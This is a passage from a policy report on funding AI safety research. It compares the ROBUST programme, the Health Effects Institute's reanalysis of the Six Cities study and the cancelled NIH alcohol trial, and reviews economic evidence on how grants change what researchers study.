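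ROBUST's ten-year length may be an even greater advantage. A Dutch doctorate usually takes about four years, so the programme can train a second group of students who build on the work of the first. The Alignment Project recommended awards of 6 to 24 months, which is too short for a doctorate. ROBUST can also give a laboratory time to recover from a failed idea, which matters for the exploratory research that companies tend to neglect.

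#### Risks for the researchers

A company that helps fund a laboratory has a reason to prefer research questions close to its business. In the EU partnership, an association with many members discusses broad topics, and a researcher can compete for a grant without asking any member. A student in a shared laboratory, however, may depend on one company for data and perhaps part of her salary.

Suppose a student discovers that the scanning software made by her partner company misses small tumours when a patient moves. If the company could delay her paper indefinitely, she might be unable to finish her thesis. It could also stop supplying the scans she needs for her next chapter. Even if the company made no threats, her supervisor might hesitate to anger it because it supports several other students.

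It is unclear what rights ROBUST's industrial partners have over publication, or what happens to a student if a partner leaves. ICAI argues that companies should be involved because responsibility is shared, but that doesn't settle either question. A rule for all 17 laboratories could allow only short publication delays and guarantee students' salaries until they finish.

We found no public interim evaluation of ROBUST. A useful one would compare the topics of ROBUST's doctoral students with those of AI students at the same universities who have no company partner, and count how many ROBUST papers report a fault in a partner's system. NWO could also ask whether the programme has kept up with the technology, since it agreed to support ROBUST in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Because the plan runs for ten years, some of the doctoral posts may still be open to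 new subjects.

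## Two precedents from health research: the Health Effects Institute and the cancelled alcohol trial

ROBUST and the other AI programmes are too recent to show how a co-funding arrangement holds up when research damages a funder.

Vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates them, have jointly funded air pollution research through the Health Effects Institute since 1980. The funding has continued despite results that were expensive for industry. Alcohol companies agreed to pay for most of a government trial of moderate drinking, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped the trial in 2018, months after it began.

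### An institute that vehicle makers and their regulator both pay for

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a non-profit in Boston that funds research on air pollution and health. Clean Air Act requirements from 1977 obliged vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. HEI's slide deck *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* describes what followed as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives then looked for a way to produce results both sides could trust, and HEI opened in 1980.

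HEI is a pooled fund with its own staff, and it typically gets half its money from EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines. The equal shares are useful mainly because the two sponsors fear opposite mistakes. Manufacturers lose money if a study exaggerates the harm from exhaust, and EPA has a weaker case for its rules if a study understates it.

HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants, reproduces the description of EPA's latest award to HEI. Research goes through these steps:

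1. HEI writes a five-year plan after consulting EPA, its industry sponsors and others.
2. Its Research Committee issues calls for proposals, obtains outside reviews and selects studies.
3. The board of directors examines the selection process and gives final approval.
4. When a study ends, a separate Review Committee assesses the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
5. HEI publishes a report on every study it funds, together with the commentary.

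EPA and the industry must agree on the board's members, but the directors are not affiliated with any sponsor, a rule set out in HEI Energy's *Our mission*. The sponsors don't approve committee members. The board's first chair, Archibald Cox, had been the Watergate special prosecutor and stayed at HEI for 21 years.

The people who chose a study have a reason to think well of it, so they are poor judges of the result. Using a separate committee to review results addresses this problem, which a firewall around selection does not. Because HEI publishes everything, a sponsor can't bury a study it dislikes, and can't easily claim that HEI has hidden one that would have helped it.

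### Reanalysing the Six Cities study

HEI's best-known test came from two studies it had not commissioned. The Six Cities study, published in 1993 by Douglas Dockery of Harvard and colleagues, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A 1995 study of 552,138 adults, using American Cancer Society data, found a difference of 17%. Both studies linked the extra deaths to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across.

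EPA relied partly on these studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Critics objected that the researchers might not have allowed properly for smoking or lack of exercise, and that a few years of pollution measurements couldn't represent a lifetime's exposure. Industry and members of Congress also wanted the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so in April 1997 it asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis. The American Cancer Society later made the same request.

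The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the board appointed a nine-member expert panel to oversee the work and excluded anyone who had been affiliated with either study. The board did not automatically exclude people who had publicly expressed opinions on the new limits, and one panel member, Suresh Moolgavkar, had published criticism of the evidence on particles.

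A separate advisory board included an epidemiological critic, Frederick Lipfert, along with people from EPA, Mobil and the United Auto Workers union. The board commented early on the questions and the analysis plan, but the expert panel made the decisions. HEI also presented the plan for public comment.

Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel checked whether the leading candidates had done research to support one side in the dispute over the limits, had worked closely with the original researchers, or had helped write EPA's scientific review. It recommended a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

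All parties then signed a data agreement. It let Krewski's team use the original records on a dedicated, secure computing facility but required the team to return or destroy its copies afterwards. HEI's reviewers could see the team's new data under confidentiality agreements. The original researchers supplied documents and explanations and had a right to comment on the results in the published report, but they took no part in the reanalysis.

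#### What Krewski's team found

The team first checked a sample of the original records and repeated the original calculations. It found a few errors, none of which mattered much. The recalculated relative risk of death was 1.28 instead of 1.26 in the Six Cities study and 1.18 instead of 1.17 in the Cancer Society study.

These figures compare different ranges of pollution: 18.6 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air in the first study and 24.5 in the second. Both studies used a Cox model, a standard way to compare death rates. In its simplest form, each extra microgram multiplies the death rate by the same factor, so a difference of *d* micrograms gives a relative risk of *e*^(*βd*). Solving for *β* in each study and setting *d* to 10 makes the results comparable. Ten extra micrograms are associated with about 14% more deaths in the Six Cities study and 7% more in the Cancer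 Society study. The reanalysis confirmed both results but did not explain why one effect was twice as large as the other.

Krewski's team then varied the assumptions. Adding exercise, marital status and lung function made no material difference. Other changes weakened the link:

- When the team allowed for the general fall in pollution during the Six Cities study, the association with deaths dropped substantially, though it remained statistically significant.
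- Neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates, so they don't provide fully independent evidence. Correcting for this reduced the estimates from the Cancer Society data.
- Including sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes from burning coal and oil, also reduced the estimated effect of fine particles.

The last result mattered for policy because a limit on particles would prevent fewer deaths if another pollutant caused some of them. HEI's reviewers cautioned that the correction for neighbouring cities might be too strong for pollutants that spread over whole regions, as fine particles do. They agreed with Krewski's team that the original association held, but added that no single study of this kind could prove that pollution caused the deaths.

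#### How the two sides reacted

EPA kept its evidence, with more qualifications than before. It later paid for further work on the Cancer Society participants through HEI, according to an EPA grant record. The vehicle makers also kept funding HEI, which is the best evidence that they accepted it as fair. However, they may have stayed partly because leaving after an unwelcome result would have looked bad.

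The reanalysis did not end the political dispute. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Groundbreaking air pollution study marks 30 years* mentions resistance from industries that relied on fossil fuels, and adds that many later studies confirmed the findings. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes how Congress and EPA itself attacked the Six Cities study as "secret science." An outside team had examined the data, but this could not satisfy people who wanted the data made public.

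The case is also a milder test of HEI's independence than it first appears. According to Harvard Magazine, the findings were costly for operators of fossil-fuel power plants. HEI's main private sponsors were vehicle makers, which may have had less to lose.

### Criticism and a shrinking public share

HEI's work is slow. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by Congress's auditors, counted 49 research projects under way and only four complete, six years after HEI opened.

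HEI also overstates its freedom to choose topics. Its report on the reanalysis claims "complete autonomy in setting its research priorities". In the 2025 award description, HEI's main objective is to fund research on needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors" in the five-year plan. The sponsors don't choose or design the studies, but they influence which subjects HEI studies. The balance between EPA and the vehicle makers would not stop HEI from neglecting a subject that both preferred to avoid.

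That balance is now under strain. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) includes these figures.

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Loss for the year | $2.2 million | $2.5 million |

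If all the industry money went to the main programme, EPA's share of the two sponsors' contributions to it fell from 45% to 30%. Some may have gone elsewhere, since oil companies also support HEI. EPA still provided more than half of HEI's total income if the energy contracts are counted, but those contracts fund energy research.

In September 2025 EPA awarded HEI $15 million for the next five years. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) lists $25 million for 2015 to 2020, so the new award is 40% smaller before allowing for inflation. With $3 million a year from EPA and $5.25 million from industry, the public share would be about 36%. HEI could restore equal shares by accepting less from industry, but the main programme would then have only $6 million a year. When one sponsor cuts its payment, a body meant to be funded equally must therefore either shrink its programme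 or accept unequal shares.

EPA's budget is also uncertain. Congress gave the agency $8.82 billion for 2026, 3.5% less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed cutting it by a further 20%. The award record lists all $15 million as committed, which gives HEI some protection, but a government can cancel awards it has made, as the end of USAID showed.

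HEI's design depends on a regulator that wants to know about harm as much as the industry wants to avoid paying for it, and the regulator's interests may be changing too. EPA's goals for the award include clean air, but also American energy dominance and bringing back car industry jobs. In January 2026 the agency announced that it would stop putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, citing uncertainty in the estimates. Human Rights Watch's *US Will Stop Considering Pollution's Cost to Health* (2026) notes that EPA had valued the net benefits of its 2024 particle limits at up to $46 billion by 2032. An agency spokesperson said EPA would still consider the effects on health.

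### The trial of moderate drinking

The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial was meant to settle whether a drink a day protects the heart. Researchers planned to assign nearly 8,000 people at random to have one drink a day or abstain. A randomised trial suited the question because people who choose to drink moderately may differ from abstainers in income, diet and much else.

The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, the part of NIH that studies alcohol, promised $20 million. MDLinx's *NIH withdrawal from controversial trial leaves the question* puts the private contribution at $67.7 million, or 77% of the combined total. The private money was to come from Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. The companies paid through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a non-profit that raises private money for NIH research.

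The foundation handled the money, but officials and researchers also dealt with the industry directly. NIH investigators traced these contacts back to 2013. *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry "bias"* (2018), a news report in the *BMJ*, describes how government scientists seeking the companies' money told executives that the trial could provide the evidence "necessary if alcohol is to be recommended as part of a healthy diet".

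In emails in August 2014, Kenneth Mukamal, the trial's lead researcher, also answered questions about its methods from Diageo, Anheuser-Busch InBev and a trade association, according to Movendi International's *NIH Shuts Down Controversial Alcohol Study, Citing Improper Ties To Alcohol Industry*. Movendi campaigns against alcohol, but it attributes much of its account to the *New York Times* and the broadcaster NPR. Answering a donor's questions doesn't prove that a researcher changed the study to please it. The pitch to executives is more damaging because it offered the companies a commercially valuable result before anyone had collected data.

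NIH rules prohibited officials from soliciting such donations, according to Carome in the consumer group statement *Public Citizen Supports NIH Advisory Panel's Recommendation to Terminate Ongoing Alcohol Health Study*.

#### How the design favoured a benefit

NIH doubted that the trial would properly address other consequences of moderate drinking, such as cancer. In a hypothetical trial with 4,000 drinkers and 4,000 abstainers, suppose 330 drinkers and 400 abstainers have a heart attack or stroke. The difference of 70 is well above the √(400 + 330), or about 27, that chance alone would typically produce, so the benefit is clear.

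Now suppose that drinking also raises the number of people with a certain cancer from 20 to 26. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7, so the researchers would report a clear benefit for the heart and no clear evidence of an increase in this cancer, even though the drinks had caused six extra cases. These numbers are invented to show that a trial large and long enough to measure a common outcome can easily miss a rarer or slower one.

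A trial on heart disease can reasonably concentrate on the heart, but the companies hoped for a general recommendation to drink moderately, which would also depend on the harms of drinking. Marion Nestle, a nutrition researcher at New York University, put the objection more bluntly to Vox, arguing that researchers who wanted to prove moderate drinking was good for people would design a study like this one. Her comment appears in Alcohol Justice's *National Institutes of Health Must Shut It Down Now*.

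#### The internal review

The *New York Times* reported the contacts with industry on 17 March 2018, about a month after the trial began in earnest. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, ordered an inquiry within days. Anheuser-Busch InBev stopped funding the trial on 9 June, and NIH announced on 15 June that it would end the trial. By then the trial had spent $11.8 million of the private donations (Healio 2018, citing NIH's announcement).

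The reviewers concluded that the dealings between staff and industry appeared to "intentionally bias the framing" of the trial's scientific premise. They also found "significant process irregularities" in how staff developed the funding competition. PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018) quotes their view that the way officials secured the money "casts doubt" on whether anyone could believe or act on the results. These findings are persuasive because the agency was criticising its own staff and gave up a large trial as a result.

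A later review of moderate drinking, described in the National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts*, reached no conclusion with high certainty. The organisation noted that high certainty is unlikely without a randomised trial. By contributing to the trial's cancellation, the companies' involvement helped to prevent research that might have answered a question of public interest.

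### Why the intermediary worked in only one case

Both arrangements placed an organisation between the companies and the researchers. They differed most before any researcher received a grant.

| Point of influence | Health Effects Institute | Alcohol trial |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the call | Sponsors help set broad priorities; a committee free of them writes the calls | Officials and the lead researcher discussed the trial with companies in advance |
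| Selecting projects | Independent committee and board | NIH, through a competition with "process irregularities" |
| Setting award terms | HEI makes its own agreements with researchers | A foundation passed on the companies' money |
| Controlling results | HEI publishes every study with an outside commentary | NIH stopped the trial before it had results |
| Renewing or ending the money | Either sponsor can reduce its support | One company left; NIH then ended the trial |

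In both cases, companies had some contact with the people planning the research. In the reanalysis, a Mobil employee could comment on the plan, but critics of industry could too, and an independent panel decided what to do with the advice. In the alcohol trial, officials talked to the companies while asking them for money, and no comparable group represented people who expected alcohol to do harm.

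The foundation could not correct this because it handled the companies' money but did not keep the companies away from the scientific question. The same limit applies to the intermediary that helps administer OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, although OpenAI's money arrived after the call had closed. For other AI programmes, a public record of meetings with companies before a call opens would be more informative than a statement that the companies had no vote on proposals.

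### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

HEI began with a law that required manufacturers to test their emissions. They could do the testing themselves and have EPA distrust the results, or share the cost of research that both sides might trust. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Alignment Project voluntarily, so they can leave without taking on a more expensive obligation. An AI version of HEI would be much stronger if companies were required to pay for independent testing and could meet that requirement by funding the joint institute.

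AI companies also control the models that researchers want to study. A frontier lab can refuse access to its model's weights or change the model during a study. Vehicle makers could not have stopped HEI's work by withholding data, because anyone with the right equipment can measure the air outside a school, and Harvard and the American Cancer Society held the data for the reanalysis. The results of an AI study may also concern one named product, whereas HEI mostly studies pollution that many companies produce, so those companies can more easily share any embarrassment.

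The reanalysis offers a useful model for access. An AI company could let an independent team examine a model on a secure system, under an agreement that protects trade secrets but leaves the team free to publish its conclusions. The company could comment in the same report but not change the findings. However, Harvard asked for its reanalysis, and a company that expects unfavorable findings has less reason to request one.

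Speed is a harder problem. HEI published the reanalysis 39 months after Harvard's request. A review of ChatGPT that began at its release in November 2022 and took as long would have appeared in February 2026, long after users had moved on to other models. HEI's reanalysis was still useful after the delay because fine particles in 2000 were much the same as in 1997. An AI institute would need to choose its reviewers and agree on terms of access before a dispute arose, and spend more of its money on test methods that researchers can apply to the next model.

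## Does public money change what researchers study?

A public programme can attract researchers to a topic they would otherwise have ignored. It can also lead companies to spend more or less of their own money. If the programme ends, the researchers who remain may do a different kind of work. Each of these effects needs its own evidence.

It is hard to know what researchers would have studied without public money, because those who win grants differ from those who lose, and governments tend to fund subjects that already look promising. The best studies therefore use changes in funding that had little to do with the researchers or the promise of their work. Most of these studies cover medicine and defence, where the sums are large and the records go back decades.

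### The price of a new topic

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how much money it takes to get a scientist to work on a different subject. He used data from NIH, which usually lets scientists propose their own projects but sometimes sets money aside for a narrow topic. These targeted calls cover subjects such as brain tumours in children and offer roughly $2–3 million each (Myers 2019, *Scientist led or mission oriented*).

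His data contain about 20 million pairs of one scientist and one targeted call. On average, the chance that the scientist in a pair applied was about 1 in 1,800. A text-matching program compared each call with the scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare words, so two documents that both keep mentioning dengue count as closer than two that both mention cells.

Myers then estimated the cost of switching as follows:

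1. He measured how much more likely scientists were to apply when a call offered more money.
2. He measured how much more likely they were to apply when a call was closer to their earlier work.
3. He divided one effect by the other to find how much extra money makes up for a given distance.

A large call attracts many applicants, which lowers everyone's chance of winning and makes scientists look less interested in money than they are. Myers therefore predicted the number of rivals for each call and adjusted the estimate for it. In one version of the model in Myers's appendix, one standard deviation of closeness has the same effect on applications as 6.8 standard deviations of money without this adjustment, and 4.3 with it.

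Myers's main result is that a project one standard deviation further from a scientist's current work needs about four times as much expected funding to be equally attractive. His example is a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species. A project one standard deviation further away would be a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys. Outsiders would hardly notice the difference, but if the dengue project offered her $330,000 a year, the other would have to offer about $1.3 million to appeal to her equally. That gap matches the extra $1 million a year in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

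In his lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2023) also expresses the result as an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that a 1% change in funding changes a researcher's topic by about 0.1%. If that holds for large changes, a 30% change of topic requires 300% more money, or four times the original amount. Myers's 2019 article puts the price of a 30% change at roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants.

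All these sums are expected values, meaning the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. The Alignment Project's awards average £450,000, but fewer than 7.5% of applicants won one, so a typical applicant could expect less than £34,000. On Myers's estimates, that should attract mainly people who already work on something close to AI alignment. The comparison exaggerates how hard it is to attract other researchers, though, because they can write a 500-word expression of interest without changing their research, and have to change it only if they win.

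A funder can also bring a call closer to researchers' existing work instead of raising the payment. In Myers's data, closeness matters far more than the size of the call. Scientists whose work is among the closest 1% to a call are much more likely to apply than those at the 80th percentile, and the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) describes the effect of closeness as roughly 100 times larger than that of size. UK AISI's separate questions for each academic discipline had this advantage. Tailoring questions this way costs almost nothing and may attract more newcomers than doubling the budget.

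#### How far to trust the estimate

Myers's method would give misleading results if NIH chose topics that scientists liked or disliked for reasons other than the distance from their earlier work. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's research, which suggests that the topics are unpopular. If so, some of the extra money would compensate scientists for working on a dull topic, not for moving away from their earlier work. Congress may have the opposite effect, since it tends to request research on diseases that affect many people and offer good scientific opportunities.

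Myers checked whether winning a grant changed what scientists published. NIH reviewers judge proposals by scientific field, but the money comes from separate institutes, most of which deal with particular diseases. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of funding if one goes to an institute with more money that year. Using these differences, he found that winners of targeted grants published more than unsuccessful applicants and that their papers were closer to the subject of the call for proposals.

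It is unclear how long the change lasts. In 2019 Myers wrote that both effects faded after four to five years, but in his 2023 slides he answered "yes" to whether the changes of direction persist. The appendix covers only the five years after the award decision, so it can't show whether scientists moved permanently. Alignment Project awards were to last at most two years, so UK AISI would be unwise to assume that the winners will stay in the field without further support.

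Even when targeted money leads to more research, much of that research may be on other topics. The same slides by Myers describe his study with Lauren Lanahan of US Department of Energy grants to small firms. The department asks for specific technologies, and some states add between 25% and 100% to the federal award, so some technologies receive extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise. Each additional $1 million led to about 2.9 patents worldwide, but only 37% of them closely matched the requested topic. Grant winners produced 26% of the patents.

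In AI safety, such spillovers could be harmful as well as useful. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might also make it a better tool for someone with bad intentions.

#### Would AI researchers be cheaper to move?

Some of the obstacles to changing topics in medicine don't apply to AI. A biologist who changes topic may need a machine that costs more than $100,000, while a machine learning researcher can often use the same computers. Her skills may also transfer more easily, since training a model to write code and testing whether it cheats involve some of the same techniques.

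Other costs could be higher because frontier labs can offer machine learning researchers salaries that no science agency can match. A grant has to compete with those offers as well as with the researchers' current work. Myers also studied a field with about 140,000 potential applicants, far more than the number of people in AI safety. A funder that wants more safety researchers must either pay specialists from distant fields to move or support people who would have worked on safety anyway.

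Doctoral scholarships might change the research agenda more cheaply than grants to established professors, because the costs of changing topic that Myers measured come largely from specialisation, and first-year doctoral students have not specialised yet. The results would take years to appear. Myers's data can't confirm that scholarships would be cheaper, because they cover established applicants.

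Although switching costs are high, Myers estimates in the published version that the extra cost of targeted calls may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. NIH could find such scientists in a very large pool, which a call on AI control would not have.

### Does public money add to private spending or replace it?

Economists have argued about this since the 1950s. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999; published 2000) reviewed about 30 statistical studies of laboratories, firms, industries and countries. The more careful studies tended to find crowding in, where public money draws in more private money. But the review calls the overall findings "ambivalent" and does not treat the number of studies on each side as settling the question.

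Their main objection was that few of the studies resembled an experiment. Suppose a government gives a research contract to a firm that was already about to expand its laboratory. Public and private spending both rise, and a simple comparison makes it look as if the contract caused the expansion. The opposite error is possible if governments support declining industries.

David and colleagues concentrated on public contracts and grants to manufacturing firms, not universities. In some cases they cite, the companies stood to gain so much from the research that they would probably have paid for it themselves. They wanted economists to identify the conditions under which public money replaces private money, instead of looking for one answer for every programme.

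#### Evidence from defence budgets

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) used military spending to try to establish causation. Defence budgets often change for political and military reasons, and these changes affect some industries much more than others. The study combined data on industries in OECD countries with data on individual French firms.

Suppose aerospace normally receives 40% of a country's defence research money and textiles receive 1%. If a foreign crisis raises the national total by €100 million, we would expect aerospace to receive €40 million more and textiles €1 million more. Neither industry caused the crisis, so if private research then grows faster in aerospace, the extra public money is a likely reason, unless the crisis also made companies expect larger orders for aircraft.

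Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to roughly 5% more private research in the same industry or firm, an effect called crowding in. The amount of private money added depends on how much each side already spends. If the government spends €100 million and companies spend €400 million, another €10 million of public money brings in about €20 million of private money.

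The same percentages give an implausibly large result for AI safety. If a government spent £10 million and companies spent £1 billion, an extra £1 million from the government would lead companies to spend another £50 million. The estimate comes from industries where the state is a major customer and often pays the companies directly, whereas most AI safety grants go to universities and non-profits.

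In *Crowding-Out Innovation*, Atanassov and Nanda found that companies spent less on research after unexpected increases in defence spending, and that their inventions became less novel and less valuable. Governments had borrowed to pay for the increases, leaving less finance for companies, and the decline was steepest among firms that depended on outside funding.

These findings are compatible because Moretti and colleagues studied research money while Atanassov and Nanda studied defence spending as a whole. An industry could gain from a research contract even as government borrowing made it harder for other firms to raise money. Borrowing is not a serious concern for AI safety grants, since a £27 million fund is far too small to affect financial markets.

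#### From public science to company research

Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied NIH grants, which are closer to the university grants in AI safety. Their study, summarised in the slides by Myers, uses a peculiarity in how NIH ranks proposals. Reviewers score each proposal, but NIH funds it according to its rank within its group. A proposal with a mediocre score can therefore win funding in a weak group but not in a stronger one, so some research areas receive extra money.

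An additional $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.3 more industry patents. Companies increased their total research spending and did not cut other research to pay for the new work. About half the additional patents concerned diseases other than the one the funding was meant to address.

AI companies could respond similarly to a useful safety method, as Google DeepMind did when it endorsed foundation-funded AI control research. But a frontier lab has less to gain from a test that finds dangerous abilities in its own model than a drug company has from turning a public discovery into a treatment it can sell. The lab might therefore welcome the published test and spend nothing further.

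#### When there are too few researchers

More money also does little if nobody is available to do the work. David and colleagues note that tax credits can push up the price of scarce research inputs, and the same reasoning applies to grants. Suppose total pay for AI safety researchers rises from £100 million to £120 million, but competition for staff raises salaries by 15%. Spending rises by 20%, but the amount of research rises by only about 4%.

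A joint programme can fund work that would have been done anyway, even if no company cuts its budget. If a university uses a new grant to hire a researcher from a safety non-profit, she may do nearly the same work for a different employer. Grants that train new researchers avoid this problem better than grants used to hire existing specialists, but only once the training is finished.

### When public money disappears

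In 2004 the US government cut what DARPA, its defence research agency, spent on university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. One reason it gave was that companies were funding more university research. Babina, He and colleagues begin *Cutting the Innovation Engine* with this decision and ask whether private money is a good replacement.

They used records from 22 American universities for 2001 to 2017 that list every person paid from a research grant. They linked these people to tax records, patents and publications. To find cuts that had little to do with the promise of the research, they looked for federal programmes where:

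- funding fell by at least 40% in one year;
- funding later returned to its earlier level;
- there had been no large change in the two years before the cut.

Sixty-one programmes met these conditions, and 210 without a large cut served as the comparison group. About 1,300 people depended on the affected programmes for more than half their funding, compared with 16,700 in the comparison group. Babina and colleagues compared how the two groups changed. For example, if papers per person fell from 10 to 8 in the affected group and rose from 10 to 10.5 in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be a loss of 2.5 papers per person.

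| Outcome | Change after a large federal cut |
|---|---|
| A researcher's total funding | 14% lower |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | 29% higher |
| Publications | 15% lower |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | About twice as high |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | About 80% lower |

The changes in patents and start-ups look large partly because both are rare. In an average year, about 23 people in 10,000 were inventors on a patent, and a similar number founded a high-tech company. The fall in publications affected far more people. Most of the lost papers were basic research, in high-impact journals or frequently cited. The extra patents tended to be less useful to later inventors.

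Private money replaced only part of the loss. It made up about 13% of research funding in the sample on average, so a 29% increase would add less than 4% to a typical budget.

#### Less money or different money

Babina and colleagues asked whether the changes came from researchers having less money or from getting it from other sources. Patents increased while papers fell, which suggests that the source mattered, because a loss of money alone should have reduced both.

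Contract terms are a likely reason. A federal grant usually leaves researchers free to publish their results or start a company with them, while the industry contracts that the team examined give the sponsor broad rights. When a private organisation owned a patent, it had funded the research over 40% of the time, compared with 1.6% expected by chance.

The evidence that the cuts caused these changes is strong for a study of this kind. The two groups had followed similar trends before the cuts, and the effects were concentrated among researchers without a recent award, who would have needed new money soonest. A temporary cut is also unlikely to reflect a lasting loss of interest in a field. However, the publication data cover only biomedicine, so the 15% fall may not apply to the computer scientists discussed at the start of the article.

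In AI safety, the effect would depend on who replaced the government as funder. Foundations pay for much of the research and generally want it published, so a team that moved from an NSF grant to one from Coefficient Giving might work as openly as before. If a frontier lab hired the same team, some of its results could become company secrets, and patent records would not show the change. Public money also makes up a smaller share of AI safety funding than it did of research funding at the 22 universities, where the federal government supplied about 80%. Losing one programme would therefore hurt fewer people, but those who could not or would not take company money would have few other options.

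#### Interruptions and the cuts of 2025

Even a short interruption in funding can lead staff to leave. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied laboratories whose NIH grants lapsed for more than 30 days before renewal, and found that some of the staff left employment in the United States. The Good Science Project notes that many of the people on these grants are graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Unlike a professor with a permanent post, they may have to find another job if a decision takes two months.

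Gaps in funding are a particular danger for a small field. Successful applicants to the second round of the AI Safety Fund waited more than ten months, and UK AISI withdrew its plan for a second Alignment Project round in 2026. If a newly trained safety researcher takes a job in ordinary product development during such a gap, the next funder has to train someone else.

The recent American cuts are much larger than those Babina and colleagues studied. According to Legal Planet's *How Trump's War on Research Hurts the US Economy* (2025), a critical commentary, the administration had cancelled billions of dollars in university grants by August 2025 and proposed to cut federal research funding almost in half.

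A paper in *Science* by Azoulay, Matt Clancy and colleagues estimates how a 40% cut to past NIH funding might have affected new drugs. Clancy describes the method in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* The team used review scores to identify the weakest 40% of grants awarded between 1980 and 2007, which the cut would have put at risk, and looked for links between those grants and new drugs approved since 2000. They found links for more than half of the drugs.

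This is a simulation, not a study of the actual cancellations. A drug's link to a threatened grant doesn't prove that the drug would never have existed without it, because another laboratory might have made the discovery or another funder might have paid. The method could also undercount, because it misses drugs that depended on public research in ways that left no written trace.

The effects of the real cuts will be difficult to measure with Babina and colleagues' method, which works best when funding falls for reasons unrelated to the research and then recovers. If officials cancel grants because of their subject or host university, the affected researchers already differed from the others before the cuts. Publications and patents also lag behind funding by years, so early studies will probably have to rely on data about jobs, enrolment and applications to other funders.

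### What AI safety programmes show so far

There is no comparable causal evidence for AI safety. The programmes have published relevant facts, but these mostly describe who applied and what the winners planned to do.

UK AISI reported that more than 800 teams from 466 institutions applied to the Alignment Project. That shows wide interest, but the number of institutions doesn't measure how many applicants were new to the field. Someone already working on alignment at a university that had never applied before would make the programme seem to have reached new people. UK AISI could measure this better by counting how many applicants, and how many winners, had never published on alignment.

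The winners include economists and physicists, which is more encouraging. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris built their careers on economic theory, and their project applies it to AI control. But they are still using mechanism design, so the grant may have given them a new application for a familiar method. That can be what a funder wants, but it is a smaller move than their change of subject suggests, and it fits Myers's finding that scientists prefer funding calls close to what they already do.

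The NSF programme with Open Philanthropy is weaker evidence of a shift, since most of its grant holders seem to have stayed in fields they already knew. The Georgia Tech team echoed the wording of the call, but that alone doesn't show that its research changed.

Statements from grant holders have the same weakness. A researcher who says that a grant changed what she studies may be right, but she knows that funders like to hear it. Her publication record before and after the award would be better evidence, especially if compared with the records of unsuccessful applicants.

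### A test for AI safety grants

A funder could compare the applicants who barely won with those who barely lost. Their proposals would be of similar quality, so later differences in their research would be more likely to come from the award. The test could work like this:

1. Before the competition, the funder asks all applicants for permission to follow their publications and jobs for five years.
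2. The review panel scores every full proposal, and the funder keeps the scores.
3. Independent specialists classify each applicant's papers from the three years before the decision and the five years after it, without knowing who won.
4. Researchers compare the share of papers on AI safety among applicants just above and just below the cut-off.
5. They also record where the losers found money or work.

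Specialists judging whether a team changed topic should read the methods and results as well as the abstracts, because a team can adopt the funder's vocabulary without changing its research. Information about what rejected applicants did next would help measure crowding out. The awards probably replaced some company spending if many of those applicants did the same research at a frontier lab, and probably added safety research if they returned to their old subjects.

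#### The problem with 60 awards

The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals and rejected 41. To see whether that is enough, let *σ* be the standard deviation in the share of applicants' papers that concern AI safety, and let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of winners and losers. The smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

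2.8 × *σ* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

Nobody has published *σ* for these applicants, so the following figures assume 30 percentage points. Adjusting for applicants' earlier papers makes the comparison more precise, because people who worked on safety before are likely to do so again. If the correlation between their earlier and later shares of safety papers is 0.7, the smallest detectable difference falls by about 29%.

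| Comparison | Winners | Losers | Smallest detectable difference | Using earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the shortlist | 60 | 41 | 17 points | 12 points |
| The 20 closest on each side of the cut-off | 20 | 20 | 27 points | 19 points |
| Several rounds combined | 141 | 141 | 10 points | 7 points |

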